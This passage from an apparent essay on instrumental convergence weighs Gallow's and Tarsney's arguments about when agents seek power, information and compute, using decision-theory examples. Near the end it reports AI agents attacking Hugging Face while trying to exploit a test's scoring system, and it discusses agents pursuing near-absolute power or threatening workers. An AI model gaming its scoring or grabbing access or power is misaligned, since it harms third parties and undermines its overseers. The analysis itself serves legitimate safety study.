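Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but he counts what the agent did as part of the outcome, so an agent may like or dislike the act of looking for its own sake. An agent with random desires and only two simple acts to choose from is then equally likely to prefer either. Gallow does find biases towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow more choices later and, in many decisions, keeping one's present desires. He finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement or resources. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, because an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is smarter.

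In the lamp example, suppose the agent may care whether it looked, and the strength of its desire for each combination (such as "looked and lit") comes independently from the same bell curve. About 69% of random agents would then look at the switch, compared with practically all of them if they cared only about the lamp and the fuse. Looking still has the advantage because it leaves less to chance and gives the agent a real choice between light and darkness. Gallow's assumptions therefore weaken the case for seeking information here but don't remove it.

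Gallow also objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If "power" means an ability that serves one's ends and requires no sacrifice, then it is useful by definition, as is anything else that fits that description. Tarsney concedes that his first two propositions are elementary, but replies that they also show when agents would give something up or take risks for power, and that they apply to more specific goals such as survival and information. He compares them with Good's theorem, which is informative even though information is almost never free.

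This is a fair answer to the charge of triviality, but it doesn't address Gallow's point about costs. To predict whether an agent will build a laboratory, we need to know how much it cares about the result and what else it could do with the money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's argument and suggests that some predictions of power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about how AI systems work.

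### Why thinking needs a different model

Tarsney counts both new evidence and better extraction from old evidence as acquiring information. His argument works as it stands only for new evidence.

Tarsney's agent always finds the best strategy in its tree. Like the ideal Bayesian in Good's proof, it has therefore already worked out everything its data imply. If a binary digit of pi determined the switch's position, the agent would already know where the switch was, and calculating the digit would add nothing to its set of lotteries.

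To give the calculation a value, we have to model the agent as bounded. Its decision tree needs a chance node for the result of the calculation, where the agent gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. Calculating then widens the agent's options just as looking does, if the agent trusts its own thinking in the sense described in the first section.

But the proofs of Propositions 1 and 2 assume that the agent picks the best lottery from the larger set, and a bounded agent may not find the best strategy in a larger tree. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has selected. A chess player with ten seconds left may do better choosing among three sensible moves than among all thirty legal ones.

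These results more directly support the prediction that agents will seek observations than the prediction that they will seek compute for thinking. The case for compute depends on how far the agent is from finishing its calculations and how well it can use more options.

### When information is not worth having

The most common reason to do without information is that getting it takes more resources than it is worth. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep recounting them to be sure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is wrong, and each check removes nine tenths of the remaining risk. The first check raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If checking takes no resources, the agent will go on checking forever. If the resources each check uses are worth as much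 to the agent as 0.05 points, it will stop after two.

An agent may also lose by being known to have information. Suppose a flood will destroy one of two farmers' fields, with equal probability, and the other field will yield 100 tonnes. The farmers can agree before the flood to share the harvest, which guarantees each 50 tonnes. If each farmer's utility is the square root of the tonnes they receive, sharing gives each a utility of about 7.1. Without the agreement, each gets either 100 tonnes or nothing, for an average utility of 5.

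Now suppose one farmer openly buys a perfect flood forecast. The other will refuse to share, because the buyer would agree only if the buyer's own field were going to flood. Both then average 5, so the buyer is worse off even if the forecast was free. If the buyer can keep the forecast secret, though, they will agree to share only when sharing helps them, and the buyer's average rises to about 8.5. An agent among rivals may therefore want information only if it can hide that it has it.

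Predictions of the agent's own choices can cause similar problems, as when the evidential reasoner in the first section refused a free look inside the box. In Gallow's version, an AI that collects paperclips would even give up 90 of them to avoid hearing the prediction. Tarsney's trees exclude such cases because their chance events have fixed probabilities.

Some agents would refuse free information because they don't maximise expected utility. Suppose an agent judges each option by the lowest expected payoff that its evidence allows. It can take 40 for certain or bet on a fair coin that pays 100 for heads. The bet's expected payoff is 50, so it bets. Someone has also drawn one ball from an urn of black and white balls in completely unknown proportions. Before the agent chooses, a helper offers to say whether the coin and ball match one of two combinations, heads with black or tails with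 white.

If the helper says yes, the chance of heads equals the share of black balls. If the helper says no, it equals the share of white balls. Either share might be zero, so after either answer the agent would value the bet at nothing and take the 40. Knowing this in advance, it would pay up to 10 to keep the helper quiet.

Tarsney calls expected-utility maximisation a substantive assumption and is sceptical of arguments that training must produce agents that satisfy it. He also notes that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should think it equally likely to be attracted to power, so such agents might still tend to seek power on balance.

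### Spending at the margin

Most agents have to use resources to get both compute and observations, so the practical question is how much of each they would seek. Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) gives a general rule, the "Resource Balance Principle". If slightly larger lungs would help an animal more than a slightly larger heart, it would do better with more lung and less heart. At the best division, a small increase in either would bring the same gain.

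With prices, the rule is to spend each dollar where it brings the largest expected gain. Let V(c, s) be the expected value of a decision, in dollars, with c units of compute and s units of observation, and let p and q be their prices. Moving a dollar from observation to compute buys 1/p more compute and gives up 1/q of observation, so the value changes by

(∂V/∂c)/p − (∂V/∂s)/q.

The agent should make the move if this difference is positive and move money the other way if it is negative. The difference is zero at the best mixture of the two. The agent should stop spending when another dollar on either would add less than a dollar of value.

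Suppose an agent manages a fishing fleet and can buy computing time or ocean sensors at $1,000 a unit. The first three units of compute would add $8,000, $4,000 and $2,000 to the expected value of the catch, and the first three sensors would add $6,000, $5,000 and $3,000. With $4,000 to spend, it should buy two units of each.

How much an agent buys also depends on how quickly the returns fall. In board games, playing strength rises roughly with the logarithm of computation. If the value of a decision rises the same way, as V = k ln c, then one more unit of compute adds about k/c. The agent stops buying when this equals the price p, so it buys

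c = k/p

units and spends k dollars in total. If k is $1,000 and an hour on a chip costs $2, it buys 500 hours. If the price falls to $1, it buys 1,000 hours for the same total. If the stakes, and therefore k, rise tenfold, it buys ten times as much.

Repeated measurements usually follow a different curve. If an agent averages s measurements with error variance σ², and its loss is k times the squared error of the average, its total cost is kσ²/s + qs. This is lowest when

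s = σ√(k/q).

Four times the stakes therefore justify only twice as many measurements. With these two curves, an agent facing ever larger stakes would spend a growing share of its budget on compute. But neither curve continues forever, because more compute doesn't help a program that already plays perfectly, and a new kind of instrument may reveal something that repeated readings never would.

### Complements and substitutes

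In the fishing example, the gains from sensors don't depend on how much compute the agent has. Often they do.

Suppose an agent wins a prize of 100 if it correctly says whether the sum of two bits is even or odd. As far as it knows, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It can calculate the first from data it already has, but only a sensor can reveal the second. Guessing is worth 50 on average. Calculating the first bit or sensing the second gains nothing on its own, because the unknown bit still makes even and odd equally likely. If the agent does both, it always wins, which is worth 50 more than guessing.

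An agent that considered each purchase separately would buy neither, even if each cost only 10. An agent has to compare combinations of purchases as well as single ones, just as the investigator in the first section should have considered two calculations together.

The example also shows that a decision can change from information-limited to computation-limited. Before the agent has the sensor, even an unlimited reasoner would win only half the time, so N and R are both 50. Reading the hidden bit raises R to 100, but N stays at 50 until the agent does the calculation.

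The gain from learning one bit alone is exactly zero only because each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the agent thinks each bit is 60% likely to be 0, it can guess "even" and be right 52% of the time. Learning either bit alone raises this to 60%, a gain of 8 percentage points. Learning both raises it to 100%, a gain of 48 points, which is three times the sum of the separate gains.

In other cases, compute and a sensor can substitute for each other. Suppose the prize depends on a single bit that the agent can either calculate or measure. Either method alone gains the agent 50, and once it has one, the other adds nothing.

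A simple test separates the two cases:

V(both) − V(compute only) − V(sensor only) + V(neither).

In the game with two bits, this is 100 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 50. A positive result means that compute and the sensor are *complements*, since each is worth more when the agent has the other. In the game with one bit, it is 100 − 100 − 100 + 50 = −50. A negative result means that they are *substitutes*. (This test compares gains in value, so it can classify two inputs differently from the elasticity of substitution in the previous section.)

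The difference determines how an agent would respond to cheaper chips. In the game with two bits, suppose the calculation and the sensor cost 30 each. Together they cost 60 and gain the agent 50, so it buys neither. If the price of the calculation falls to 10, the pair costs 40 and the agent buys both, so cheaper compute leads it to buy a sensor too.

In the game with one bit, suppose the calculation costs 20 and the sensor costs 15. The agent buys the sensor. If the price of the calculation falls to 10, the agent calculates instead, so cheaper compute removes its demand for the sensor.

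Weather forecasting is closer to the game with two bits, because satellite readings are of little use without a model, and the model needs them as a starting point. Determining protein structures is often closer to the game with one bit, since a biologist with a reliable prediction may not need to measure the shape. As AI makes calculation easier, we should expect agents to want more instruments in some fields and fewer in others.

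### What an agent would want

An agent facing a computation-limited decision should want chips, better algorithms or data that reduce the computation it needs. If the decision is information-limited and someone could obtain the missing fact, the agent should want sensors, records, permission to run experiments or a chance to ask. An agent facing either kind of decision could request compute, since some experiments run on computers.

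AI agents have already caused harm in seeking information. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) links the attack to the agents' efforts to learn how to exploit a test's scoring system. The agents were all taking cybersecurity tests, so the case is evidence that agents may seek information in unintended ways, but not that agents with very different goals would do the same.

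Sometimes neither more thinking nor any available measurement helps. Suppose an agent must send a ship to a northern or a southern port, and a strike that nobody can predict will close one of them. A delivery is worth 100, so choosing now has an expected value of 50. If the agent buys the right to redirect the ship once the strike begins, the delivery is certain. That right is worth up to 50, as much as a perfect forecast. This fits Gallow's finding that agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards acts that leave them more choices later.

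Gallow warns that this isn't the same as a bias towards safety. In one of his examples, an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Because playing leads to more choices, many random agents would play.

The shipping agent could also try to influence the strike. If it could keep both ports open by offering the dockers better pay or by threatening them, it would not need to predict which one would close. Influence is also worth up to 50 here, so the agent's choice between flexibility and influence depends on their prices and on whether it cares how it treats the dockers.

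One person's power doesn't always reduce another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could have any topping by asking, so each has complete power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't give way, one has the power to get its way only if the others can't stop it. Agents may have to compete for chips, because two can't use the same chip at full capacity at once. Data are often easier to share because copying them leaves the original in place, but the secret flood forecast was valuable only because the other farmer didn't have it.

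Tarsney expects these arguments to predict behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that attractive unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would greatly set back their goals. If many strong rivals would resist, seeking power would be very risky, and knowing that power is useful would be much less help in predicting what an agent would do.
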